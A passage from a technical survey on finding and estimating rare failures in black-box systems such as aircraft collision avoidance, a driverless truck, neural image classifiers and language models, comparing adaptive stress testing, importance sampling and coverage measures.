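A second search used three aircraft heading for the same point and found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of them exposed a weakness in the design. Aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, so with three aircraft, each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. All three then get the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. The developers of ACAS X already knew of this problem and were working on it.

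### ACAS X against TCAS

To compare ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one for each system. They rewarded the search for making one system fail while the other stayed safe. The same approach suits regression testing, which compares two versions of one system.

| Search for flights where | Encounters searched | Encounters with a near-collision | Flights with a near-collision |
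|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 | 28 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 | 39 |

The search kept the ten best flights from each encounter, and flights that begin alike tend to fail alike, so the number of encounters is a better guide than the number of flights. If the systems were equally easy to break, a gap as wide as 10 to 22 would arise by chance about one time in 20. That is modest evidence for ACAS X, and ordinary random simulation gives much stronger evidence. Across 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 0.0436% with TCAS and 0.0363% with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%.

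The search is more useful for showing how the two systems fail. In one flight, TCAS issued its advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. The pilots responded late each time, so the aircraft crossed three times and nearly collided. ACAS X waits longer before alerting, which avoids unnecessary alarms. But the delay sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly, a weakness that a comparison of average rates would have hidden.

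### What search and proof each revealed

Jeannin and colleagues' proof revealed single ACAS X advisories that might lead to a collision, whereas these searches produced complete flights that end in a near-collision. Engineers can replay these flights second by second.

The search also covered parts of the system that the model leaves out, because it ran the actual program, including the part that estimates where the other aircraft is and the messages that aircraft exchange. A proof about two aircraft could not have revealed the contradictory messages exchanged among three. Lee and colleagues explain that proofs of large systems usually need simplified models or cover only part of the system.

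The search has the opposite weakness, since it cannot show that a failure is impossible. It found no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, and Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether one was possible. Jeannin and colleagues' theorem rules out a near-collision for every advisory within its safe region, provided that the pilots and aircraft behave as the model assumes.

### A commercial truck in 2026

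Until recently, researchers had tried these methods on road vehicles almost entirely with simple driving programs. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the driving software of Torc Robotics, a company that develops driverless trucks. The study was a collaboration between Stanford University and Torc.

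In the simulated test, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. At every step, the search chooses a new error and adds it to the position where the truck perceives the car. It does not control the car itself. The likelihood of each error follows a bell curve that widens with distance. For a car 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation is 2 metres along the road.

Warner and colleagues first ran 2,000 simulations with random errors, and the truck never hit the car. A simple driving program that researchers often use in such studies crashed in 40% of its random tests. The commercial software is much harder to break, which makes it a better test of the search methods.

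They then tried two of them, adaptive stress testing with reinforcement learning and diffusion-based failure sampling. The latter uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples like those it was trained on. The method starts with random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the car, trains the network on those, and uses it to generate more. The sequences become more dangerous with each repetition.

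| | Random simulation | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | About 3% |
| Average log-likelihood | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | 2 cents | 52 cents |

Comparing 300 runs with 2,000 makes both methods look better than they are, because each also needed 1,000 training runs. Adaptive stress testing also needed tuning, and Warner and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings with 300 runs each, or 4,500 runs in all. One of these settings was the learning rate, which controls how much the program changes at each training step. Raising it from 0.0003 to 0.001, with nothing else changed, cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 96% to 3%. Engineers who started with the higher rate might have concluded that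 the truck rarely crashes.

### Why more collisions can be worth less

Adaptive stress testing produced about 30 times as many collisions, but they were far less likely to happen. The average log-likelihoods differ by 1,379, which is a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in likelihood. The collisions therefore depend on errors that the bell curve would practically never produce. The factor is not a realistic ratio of crash rates, because it comes from multiplying small differences over many steps.

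This is an awkward result for a method designed to find the *most likely* failure. One possible explanation is that each run without a collision brings a large penalty, so the program scores higher with an extremely unlikely crash than with none. During tuning, collisions occurred in 72% of runs with a penalty of 1,000 and 96% with a penalty of 10,000, but the average log-likelihood fell from −2,124 to −5,360. Koren and colleagues had already warned that the method can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

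The collisions from diffusion-based sampling were each about as likely as an ordinary random run, but 2,000 random runs produced none. Each dangerous sequence of errors can be as likely as a harmless one, but so few sequences are dangerous that they are very rare as a group.

Adaptive stress testing also kept finding much the same collision. Its roughly 284 crashes were variations on one pattern, in which the truck perceives the car too far to one side, so counting them as 284 separate problems would be badly misleading. The repetition did let Warner and colleagues condense the crashes into three typical sequences of errors, which caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Short sequences that reliably cause a crash make good regression tests.

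### Which collisions were the software's fault

For each of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, Warner and colleagues calculated how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid the car. In four cases it would have had to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is beyond what its brakes can do, so they classed those collisions as unavoidable. In the other five, the truck could have stopped in time, so they classed these as failures of the planner.

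The label "planner failure" can mislead, because the planner acted on a false position. Engineers could fix the problem either by improving the truck's perception or by making the planner more cautious when positions jump about. The limit of 7 also assumes good conditions, and a truck with less grip would have more unavoidable collisions. Still, finding five avoidable crashes is more useful to the company than finding hundreds of unavoidable ones. Another ten runs came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

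The study covers a single family of scenarios. The trained stress tester also caused a collision in every run when the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter, but that is a small change. Warner and colleagues did not check any of the collisions on a real truck. They argue that a sensor within the assumed error limits should do no worse than the simulation, but the bell curve assumes that the error at each step is independent of the others. A real perception system can place a car half a metre too far left for several seconds in a row, which would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Torc funded the work, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper.

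Despite these limits, the study supports Ebert and Weyrich's case for automated black-box testing. Two automatic methods found crashes in commercial software that random simulation had missed, and they did so with very few resources and without access to the code. The study did not include tests written by the company's own engineers, so it does not show that the automatic methods work better than those tests.

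### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is hard to interpret. In one problem from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network controls a steam condenser and must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a run. Random inputs and nearly every tool failed to break this requirement. The tool Part-X, which also estimates the share of all possible inputs that would cause a failure, gave an upper limit of zero at 95% confidence. But the tool FReaK broke the requirement in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average.

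Part-X's estimate may have been right about the inputs it considered. In this version of the problem, each team could choose the shapes of its input signals, so FReaK may have tried shapes that Part-X never covered. If so, the lesson applies more widely, because every search depends on someone's choice of what to vary. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool found an input that violated the requirement that year, so someone who saw only those results might have thought the condenser was safe.

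The statistical rule for miles without a failure doesn't apply to a directed search either, because the search does not draw its tests at their natural frequency. The rule works for random simulation, where 2,000 runs without a collision rule out a failure rate above about 0.15%, provided that the simulated errors are realistic. If a directed search settles on the wrong part of the road and tries 2,000 similar cut-ins there, finding no collision is very little evidence of a low failure rate.

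Engineers can track how quickly the search reaches new states. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops testing once additional runs hardly increase coverage. This saves time, but it can end testing too early, because a search that gets stuck also stops reaching new states.

A better check is a form of defect seeding. Engineers could plant a fault in the truck's software, such as an extra delay in the radar, and run the same search with the same budget. If the search misses the planted fault, they should not trust it when it finds no failure in the original software. If it finds the fault, they have some reason for confidence, though real faults may be harder to find. Stanford AI Lab's list of open research problems includes how confident anyone can be in a system's safety when no failure has been found.

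## Estimating how often a black-box system fails

A search can find hundreds of crashes without showing how often the truck will crash on the road. The adaptive stress tester, for example, made Torc's truck crash in nearly every run by choosing the most damaging sensor errors. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) points out that testing only the worst cases gives a different failure rate from testing cases at random. To estimate the real rate, testers must account for how often each disturbance occurs in use.

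### The cost of plain random testing

The simplest method is to draw disturbances at their natural frequency, run *n* simulations and divide the number of failures by *n*. If the true failure probability is *P*, testers can expect about *nP* failures, and chance typically moves that count up or down by √(*nP*). The relative error is therefore

√(*nP*) / *nP* = 1/√(*nP*).

An error of 10% requires *nP* to be 100, or about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule. At nine minutes per simulation, the time Jha and colleagues needed for Apollo, a single computer would take about 1,700 years to complete the 100 million runs. Only three million runs without a failure can bound the rate below one in a million, but they can't give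 an estimate of it.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces failures more often and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 happens in heavy spray at close range, the truck crashes in 1% of those, and it never crashes otherwise. The true rate is one crash in a million cut-ins. Testers could make half of their simulated cut-ins the dangerous kind, which is 5,000 times the natural share, and count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. In 20,000 runs they would see about 100 crashes, and the estimate would be

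100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1 in a million.

They would get the same 10% error as before from 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

In general, let *p*(**x**) be the natural probability of a sequence of disturbances **x**, and *q*(**x**) the probability with which testers choose it. The failure probability is the sum of *p*(**x**) over all failing sequences. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(**x**) changes nothing:

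*P* = Σ *p*(**x**) = Σ *q*(**x**) · [*p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**)].

The right-hand side is the average of *p*/*q* when testers draw from *q* and count every safe run as zero. They can therefore estimate *P* by adding up the weights *p*/*q* of the failures and dividing by the total number of runs. The average is correct for any *q* that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

The choice of *q* does affect the variance, which is

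(1/*n*) (Σ *p*(**x**)²/*q*(**x**) − *P*²),

where the sum again covers the failing sequences. It becomes large if *q* is small somewhere that *p* is not. Suppose testers expect trouble in rain and make 99% of their tests wet, but the truck crashes only on dry roads, where 90% of its driving takes place. Each crash then has a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the testers need about 90 times as many runs as with plain random testing.

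*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) shows that the best possible sampling distribution *q* draws only failures, in proportion to their natural frequency. Every weight then equals the failure probability *P*, so a single run gives *P* exactly. Constructing this *q* requires already knowing *P*, so practical methods try to approximate it.

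### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member closest to the ideal *q*. Suppose the truck crashes if it overestimates the gap by more than 4.75 metres. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so this happens about once in a million times. The method then works as follows:

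1. Draw 1,000 errors from the current bell curve and simulate them.
2. Keep the 10% of runs that came closest to a crash.
3. Weight each of these runs by *p*/*q* and move the centre of the curve to their weighted average.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the runs are crashes, then fit the curve to the crashes alone.
5. Draw a new batch from the final curve and estimate *P* from its weighted crashes.

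In this example, the centre moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.0 metres. With the final curve, more than half of the runs end in a crash. Finding the curve takes 4,000 runs, and about 540 more are enough for an estimate with a 10% error. The weights in step 3 keep the curve from drifting towards errors of 10 metres, which would cause crashes but almost never occur.

Real systems respond to many disturbances at once, so the gains are usually smaller. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the method on three small language models that answered school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers. The failures were surprisingly concentrated. In one type of problem, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. For that model and problem type, the method needed up to 156 times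 fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. For every other combination of model and problem type, the saving was at most about 17-fold, and it almost disappeared where failures were common and spread out.

Even these figures are somewhat too favorable. Kim and colleagues reported the best settings they had tried, and left out those whose confidence intervals contained the true failure rate too rarely or too often. They could check this because they had tested about 100,000 versions of each problem. Testers who need importance sampling because they cannot run that many tests would have to choose their settings without this check.

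### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, avoids having to choose a family of distributions. It breaks one very small probability into several larger ones, which testers can estimate with far fewer runs:

1. Simulate 1,000 random cut-ins and keep the 100 in which the truck came closest to the other car. Suppose it came within 12 metres in all of them, so about a tenth of cut-ins get that close.
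2. Copy these 100 until there are 1,000 again, change each copy slightly at random, and simulate it. Undo the change if the truck no longer comes within 12 metres. Also undo some of the changes that make a cut-in less likely, so that common cut-ins remain more common than rare ones.
3. Keep the closest 100 again. If the limit is now 7 metres, about one cut-in in 100 gets that close.
4. Continue until at least a tenth of a batch ends in a collision, then multiply the fractions.

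If this happens in the sixth batch, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If all the runs were independent, six batches of 1,000 would give an error of about 23%, and six batches of 5,400 would reduce it to 10%. The real error is larger because the copies resemble their originals.

Corso and colleagues report that this approach handles large numbers of disturbances better than the cross-entropy method. But if the 100 cut-ins that survive the first round all happen on straight roads, small changes to them may never produce the cut-in on a bend that causes most of the crashes.

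### Training other drivers to be dangerous

In the best-known experiment on road vehicles, published in *Nature* in 2023 as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around an automated car. Most of the time, these drivers behave like the people in a large set of recordings. At selected moments, the driver posing the greatest danger may make a hostile manoeuvre, with a probability set by a neural network. If a human driver would cut in at that moment with probability 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.1, a cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.01. The network changes the probabilities at only a few of the hundreds of moments in a run, because changing them at every moment would make the weights vary so widely that the estimate would be useless.

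Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task, in which the program only had to cause crashes. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so the few moments that contribute to a crash are hard to pick out. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no manoeuvre could noticeably change the chance of a crash within about a second, and joined the remaining ones together. This discarded 99.3% of the moments in the simpler task, and the program then learned to cause crashes. Feng and colleagues proved that removing such moments makes the program's learning updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

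They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres (basic case) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
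| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

For the basic case, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic. The overall crash rate and the rate for each type of crash agreed with the estimates from the trained traffic within the precision of the experiment, so the thousandfold reduction in tests is well supported. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes had very unequal weights. The trained traffic also worked for a second driving program without retraining, again reducing the number of tests about a thousandfold.

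The much larger gains on the test tracks are not comparable. There, a real car drove among virtual ones. Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10,000 laps with their realistic traffic model, which was too many for a university group, so they used a simpler model of human driving. They calculated the figures of 25 million and 21 million tests for this simpler traffic and did not drive that many laps. The car also received the positions of the virtual cars by radio, so the experiment did not test whether its cameras would have seen them.

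### What the thousandfold gain leaves out

The 91,000 tests do not include training, which ran on a cluster with 500 processor cores and 3,500 gigabytes of memory. This computation matters less if testers can reuse the trained traffic for many software versions, as the result with the second driving program suggests. However, the program chooses hostile manoeuvres using a model of how automated cars respond. If the tested car responds very differently, the program may choose the wrong manoeuvres, and the method becomes less efficient. A follow-up, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), adjusts the traffic to account for differences between the model and each tested car. In simulated overtaking, the adjusted version needed fewer tests than an unadjusted one, but it allows only a fixed list of states and actions.

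The traffic model leaves out more. Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that describes driving in six layers, but their experiments mainly vary two, the road layout and the other vehicles. Weather and temporary changes such as roadworks belong to the other four. Taken literally, the basic result means one crash per 1.6 million miles, compared with the one per 530,000 miles that Feng and colleagues quote for American drivers. These rates don't show that the simulated car is three times as safe as human drivers, because a car could pass every one of these tests and still have the fault that led Waymo's cars to drive into closed construction lanes.

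### A precise estimate that is five times too low

Suppose the truck crashes for two unrelated reasons. Heavy spray causes one crash in a million cut-ins, and losing track of a car on a bend causes four in a million, so the true rate is five in a million. The testers' program has learned to produce spray but never bends. In 100,000 runs, it causes 1,000 spray crashes, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is

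1,000 × (1/10,000) / 100,000 = 1 in a million,

with an error of only about 3%. Ten times as many runs would reduce the error to 1% and leave the estimate five times too low. Testers usually calculate the error from the spread of the weights they observe, and a crash that never happens contributes no weight.

The estimate is still unreliable if the program does produce crashes on bends, but only very rarely. Suppose such a crash turns up once in ten million runs. Its weight is 4 in a million divided by 1 in ten million, which is 40. Out of every 100 experiments with 100,000 runs each, about 99 contain no such crash and give an estimate of one in a million, while the other contains one and gives about 401 in a million. The average over all 100 is five in a million, which is the true rate, so the method is unbiased. But a team that runs only one experiment will almost certainly get an estimate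 that is five times too low.

### Evidence that this happens

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this error in a test problem with two variables, two failure regions and a known answer. A cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the regions. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, although the spread of its results suggested an error below 5% in most cases. Multilevel splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method gave good estimates with two bell curves, but a tester who doesn't know how many failure regions there are can't know how many curves to use.

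Feng and colleagues encountered the problem during training. Their reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty is larger when the crash has a large weight. A program that learns only from tests it has chosen can therefore improve its score by avoiding the crashes that it estimates badly. When they trained the program this way, crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress, but the final estimate was too low. They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed rule, under which the most dangerous driver made a hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time. They could recognise the error because they had results from ordinary traffic to compare with, which a team that uses importance sampling to avoid hundreds of millions of tests would not have.

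The same thing happens with software that writes code. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a language model to write more secure programs and estimated how often it still wrote insecure ones. To see more failures, they sampled from an altered, less secure version, then reweighted the results. In one task, direct counting gave a failure rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. Two reweighted estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of that, with narrow intervals far below the direct count. The altered version had produced failures, but none of the faulty programs that the unaltered model wrote. In another task, one failure with a very large weight made an estimate 11 times too high, as in the one unlucky experiment in a hundred described above.

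Reichherzer and colleagues get better estimates by measuring how the failure rate changes as they alter the model, then extrapolating that trend back to the original. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, though one was only about an eighth of it. The method is not black-box, because it requires the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to each word or word fragment. It also assumes that the trend holds where nobody has measured it.

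### Mixing in ordinary tests

The simplest protection is to draw some of the tests at their natural frequency. If half of them are ordinary, *q* is always at least half of *p*, and no weight can exceed 2. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this limit to calculate a bound that holds for a fixed number of runs. With confidence 1 − *β*,

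*P* ≤ *Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*n*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*n* − 1)),

where *Z* is the ordinary importance sampling estimate, *V* is the observed variance of the weighted results, and *W* is the largest possible weight.

The last term accounts for failures that the tests have not revealed. For the truck with two kinds of crash, with 100,000 runs, half of them ordinary, and 95% confidence, the first two terms add up to about one in a million and the last is about 172 in a million. The true rate is five in a million, so the bound is correct but much too loose to be useful. Reducing the last term to one in a million would take about 17 million runs.

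A better formula could tighten this bound, but only to a limit set by the 50,000 ordinary tests, which are the only ones sure to include bends at their natural frequency. By the rule for records without failures, these tests can rule out an unsuspected kind of crash only if it occurs more than about 60 times in a million. Without further assumptions, no choice of dangerous tests can lower that limit.

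The two systems that Dietrich and colleagues tested failed fairly often. A cruise control with optimistic assumptions about braking failed in 0.85% of cases, and the new bound approached that figure faster than the standard one. For a small drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, the new bound was 1.38% after a million runs, compared with 1.43% for plain random testing. The guarantee requires independent runs and exact knowledge of both *p* and *q*. Testers must also choose *q* before they draw the runs they use in the formula.

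### Assuming that worse conditions are always worse

Arief and colleagues get a useful bound from far fewer runs by assuming more about the system. They assume that if a disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as extreme in every respect does too. So if the truck avoids a car that cuts in 10 metres ahead, travelling 5 metres per second slower than the truck, it also avoids every car that leaves a larger gap and is closer to the truck's speed. One safe run therefore clears a range of cut-ins. The method treats all uncleared disturbances as possible failures and estimates their total probability, which gives an upper limit on the true failure rate.

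In a simulation of one car following another, Arief and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimate that plain random testing would take 3.7 months. The car behind used a simple formula to keep its distance. They say only that this example is close to meeting the assumption, so the guarantee does not strictly apply even here. The guarantee also requires disturbances that follow a bell curve, though they expect to be able to relax that requirement.

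The assumption is plausible for braking but doubtful for learned perception. A truck may brake at once for a car that cuts in very close but overlook one slightly further away because of how the light falls on it. In that case, a safe run doesn't guarantee that milder ones are safe, and the upper limit can be too low.

### Do all the failures matter?

Bai and Huang (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that researchers worry too much about finding every failure region. They prove that, for a standard class of problems with very rare failures, a method can still be efficient if it covers only the most significant regions. This matters when there are so many disturbances that finding every region would take an enormous amount of computing.

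The argument works for the truck if the program misses the region with fewer crashes. A program that produces bends but no spray would give an estimate of four crashes in a million instead of five, which is close enough for most purposes. But the testers would need to know that bends cause most of the crashes, and in a black-box system they usually learn this only by finding both kinds of crash and comparing them.

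Renganathan and Booth instead keep some tests spread over the whole range of disturbances, so that their method eventually reaches every region. They prove that its estimate converges on the true probability if testing continues indefinitely, assuming that testers know *p* and that the disturbances stay within fixed limits. The proof makes the method a sensible choice for a long test campaign, but it does not show how far off the estimate may be after the few hundred runs they aim for.

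### When the assumed frequencies are wrong

Every estimate in this section, including those from plain random simulation, depends on *p*. The data and expert judgement behind *p* are weakest for the rare disturbances that cause most failures. In the gap-error example, the truck crashes when the error exceeds 4.75 metres. An assumed standard deviation of 1 metre gives a crash rate of about one in a million, but if the true standard deviation is 1.1 metres, the true rate is nearly eight in a million. More runs will not correct this underestimate.

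Real errors may also follow a different distribution or persist from one moment to the next. Hardly any recording will contain an error of nearly five standard deviations, so testers have to extrapolate how often such errors occur from the frequency of smaller ones.

Feng and colleagues had to build their own model of human driving because the standard drivers in their traffic simulator never crash. They fitted it to two large sets of recordings collected by the University of Michigan. They call their estimates unbiased in the sense that the estimates have the same average as tests in this modelled traffic. Real drivers may make dangerous manoeuvres more often than the modelled drivers do, and differences between the simulator and the real car add further error.

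With importance sampling, testers can check how much these assumptions matter without running more simulations. They can reuse their existing runs and recalculate the weights with a different *p*, provided that *q* covered the disturbances that the new *p* makes more common. For the gap errors, raising the standard deviation from 1 metre to 1.1 would increase the estimate almost eightfold. Reporting the range of estimates would be more honest than giving a single figure with a 3% error.

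## Experiments comparing the methods on the same systems

Random simulation, directed search and importance sampling can all treat the truck's software as a black box. Researchers have to test both kinds of method on the same system with the same faults to find out whether a method that uses the software's internals would do better. They began doing this with ordinary programs in the 1970s and have since done it with image classifiers and language models.

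### Reading code against running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 students look for faults in small programs. The four programs contained 34 faults, some left by the original programmers and some planted. Each person used three techniques, each on a different program:

- Code readers received the specification and the code but could not run it. They worked out what each small part did, combined the parts, and compared the result with the specification.
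- Functional testers received the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code.
- Structural testers received the code and wrote tests to execute every statement. Only then did they see the specification, which they used to judge the outputs.

The first technique is static and white-box, the second dynamic and black-box, and the third dynamic and white-box.

Among the professionals, code readers found 1.24 more faults per program than the average for functional and structural testers, and about 1.5 more per hour. Functional testers found 1.11 more per program than structural testers. In one group of students, code readers and functional testers did equally well and structural testers found one fault fewer, while in the other group no technique stood out.

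The professionals had expected functional testing, which they used most at work, to be the most effective. That is a reason to be cautious about expert ratings such as Ebert and Weyrich's.

Among the professionals, code readers found the most faults and structural testers the fewest, although both saw the source code. One reason is that executing every statement is a weak goal. The functional and structural testers' tests executed 97% of statements on average, and the percentage executed did not correlate with the number of faults found. Tests designed from existing code are also bad at revealing missing code. If the truck's programmers forgot to write a rule about the vehicle behind, for example, there is no statement for a test to execute. In the experiment, structural testers found none of the faults caused by an omission in 44% of cases.

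The two groups of testers also reported only 70% of the faults that their own tests made visible. A program that checks each output automatically could catch many of the others, provided that someone has specified what to check.

Basili and Selby mention two earlier experiments, in which Myers found reading and testing equally effective and Hetzel found reading worse than testing, but both used ways of reading code different from theirs. Careful reading can therefore match or beat testing on small programs, but the evidence doesn't show that it always will.

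For the truck, this applies to the handwritten braking rule but not to the network that recognises vehicles. People understand code by working out what each part is for and how the parts fit together, and a list of a million weights has no parts they can read in this way.

### Neuron coverage

Structural testing of a neural network has to measure coverage of something other than code, since a single input image may execute nearly all of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. One input pushes four of them above a threshold of 0 but only one above 0.75, so coverage is 67% at the lower threshold and 17% at the higher one.

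In the *DeepXplore* experiments, 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the units in three networks. Testers who use this measure can therefore look for pictures that activate the remaining units.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether aiming for it helps. They started with two standard methods for making adversarial pictures, which are pictures altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. These methods use gradients, which show how the network's output would change if each pixel changed a little. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that favours activating more units, then produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 pictures for eight networks. They looked at how coverage related to three qualities of a test set, with 64 results for each:

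| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures make the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| The pictures look realistic | 1 | 44 |
| The network's answers are varied | 3 | 21 |

Raising coverage usually failed to improve the tests and often made them worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these results are correlations and that they do not consider coverage useless, but they advise against making high coverage the goal when generating tests.

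Coverage may have looked more effective in earlier studies because they combined it with a search for adversarial inputs. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the search, rather than the coverage, found the failures. An experiment by Yan and colleagues, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) revisited in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, fits this explanation because coverage-guided tests uncovered fewer defects than gradient-guided tests. Both methods use the network's internals, so access to them alone cannot explain the difference.

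### Choosing varied pictures from outside

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compared neuron coverage with measures of how varied the test pictures are. Their best measure, geometric diversity, does not even run the network under test. A separate network turns each picture into a list of features, and these lists form the rows of a matrix *V*. The diversity of the set is

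*G* = det(*VV*ᵀ).

For two pictures with two features each, the diversity *G* is the squared area of the parallelogram that their feature vectors span. Pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. If the second picture is instead (0.8, 0.6), which is more like the first, the diversity falls to 0.36. Two identical pictures have a diversity of 0.

The researchers also needed a way to count faults, because a hundred misread pictures may all have the same cause. They grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained one network on most of the pictures in a group. It then classified 67% of the rest of that group correctly on average, but only 28% of the pictures in other groups. The groups therefore correspond roughly to separate faults.

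They then drew 60 random test sets of each size and compared diversity with the number of faults revealed. For four of their five networks, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, compared with −0.22 to 0.29 for neuron coverage. Diversity correlated with faults more consistently, but a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how the sets ranked. The paper's conclusion that coverage does not correlate with faults is a little too strong, because one of the other coverage measures, which counts the most active units in each layer, did slightly better than diversity on one network with sets of 200 and 300 pictures.

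Measuring diversity from outside the network also avoids repeating the calculation whenever developers change the network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl likewise point out that structural measures have to be recalculated after each change, but they argue that using both kinds of measure together gives more assurance.

### Newer coverage measures

Researchers have since proposed coverage measures that consider how units behave together. The best known, NLC, adds up the covariances of the units' outputs, which show how much the outputs vary and how far they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage measure at all. They observe that adding a test can reduce NLC and that the order of the tests can change it, neither of which should happen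 with a coverage measure. For example, if two tests make a single unit output 0 and 10, the variance is 25. Adding a third test with an output of 5 lowers the variance to about 17, even though the tester has tried something new.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested old and new coverage measures on transformer language models, the kind used in today's chatbots. Inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise, so the measures mostly registered that an input was new. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial inputs (4.56% according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Coverage was correlated with the variety of the inputs in most of the 33 configurations. This is only a modest benefit of white-box access, since testers can also measure variety without access to the model's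 internals.

### Driving and aircraft systems

Two of the networks in Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment steer a car from camera images. But each test was a single image, so the experiment does not show whether access to a network's internals helps find more crashes in closed-loop driving.

Jha and colleagues' fault-injection experiment is more informative because it involved a complete driving system, and knowing the software's structure clearly helped them avoid useless tests. But they compared their method only with unguided random injections, and a black-box search that learned from near misses might have eliminated much of that advantage.

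In their search for near-collisions in ACAS X, Lee and colleagues had to replay each flight from the start, which is another disadvantage of black-box validation. If a search branches 20 seconds into a 40-second flight, restoring a saved state would halve the simulation time for that branch, but it would not by itself reveal different failures.

A fair comparison would run the same search twice with the same budget and give only one run access to the planner's internal state or the network's gradients. None of these experiments did that, so they cannot show how many fewer tests a truck would need with that access.

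### Auditing with and without the weights

Language models may be able to read a network's weights even if people cannot read them the way they read code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested this by giving a language model the weights of small image classifiers, and found a mixture of skill and guesswork. The model could estimate statistics of the weights and infer how many steps the training had taken, but the researchers found no evidence that it could trace how a network turns a picture into an answer. On a network with shuffled class labels, its arithmetic was still right, but it named the wrong classes.

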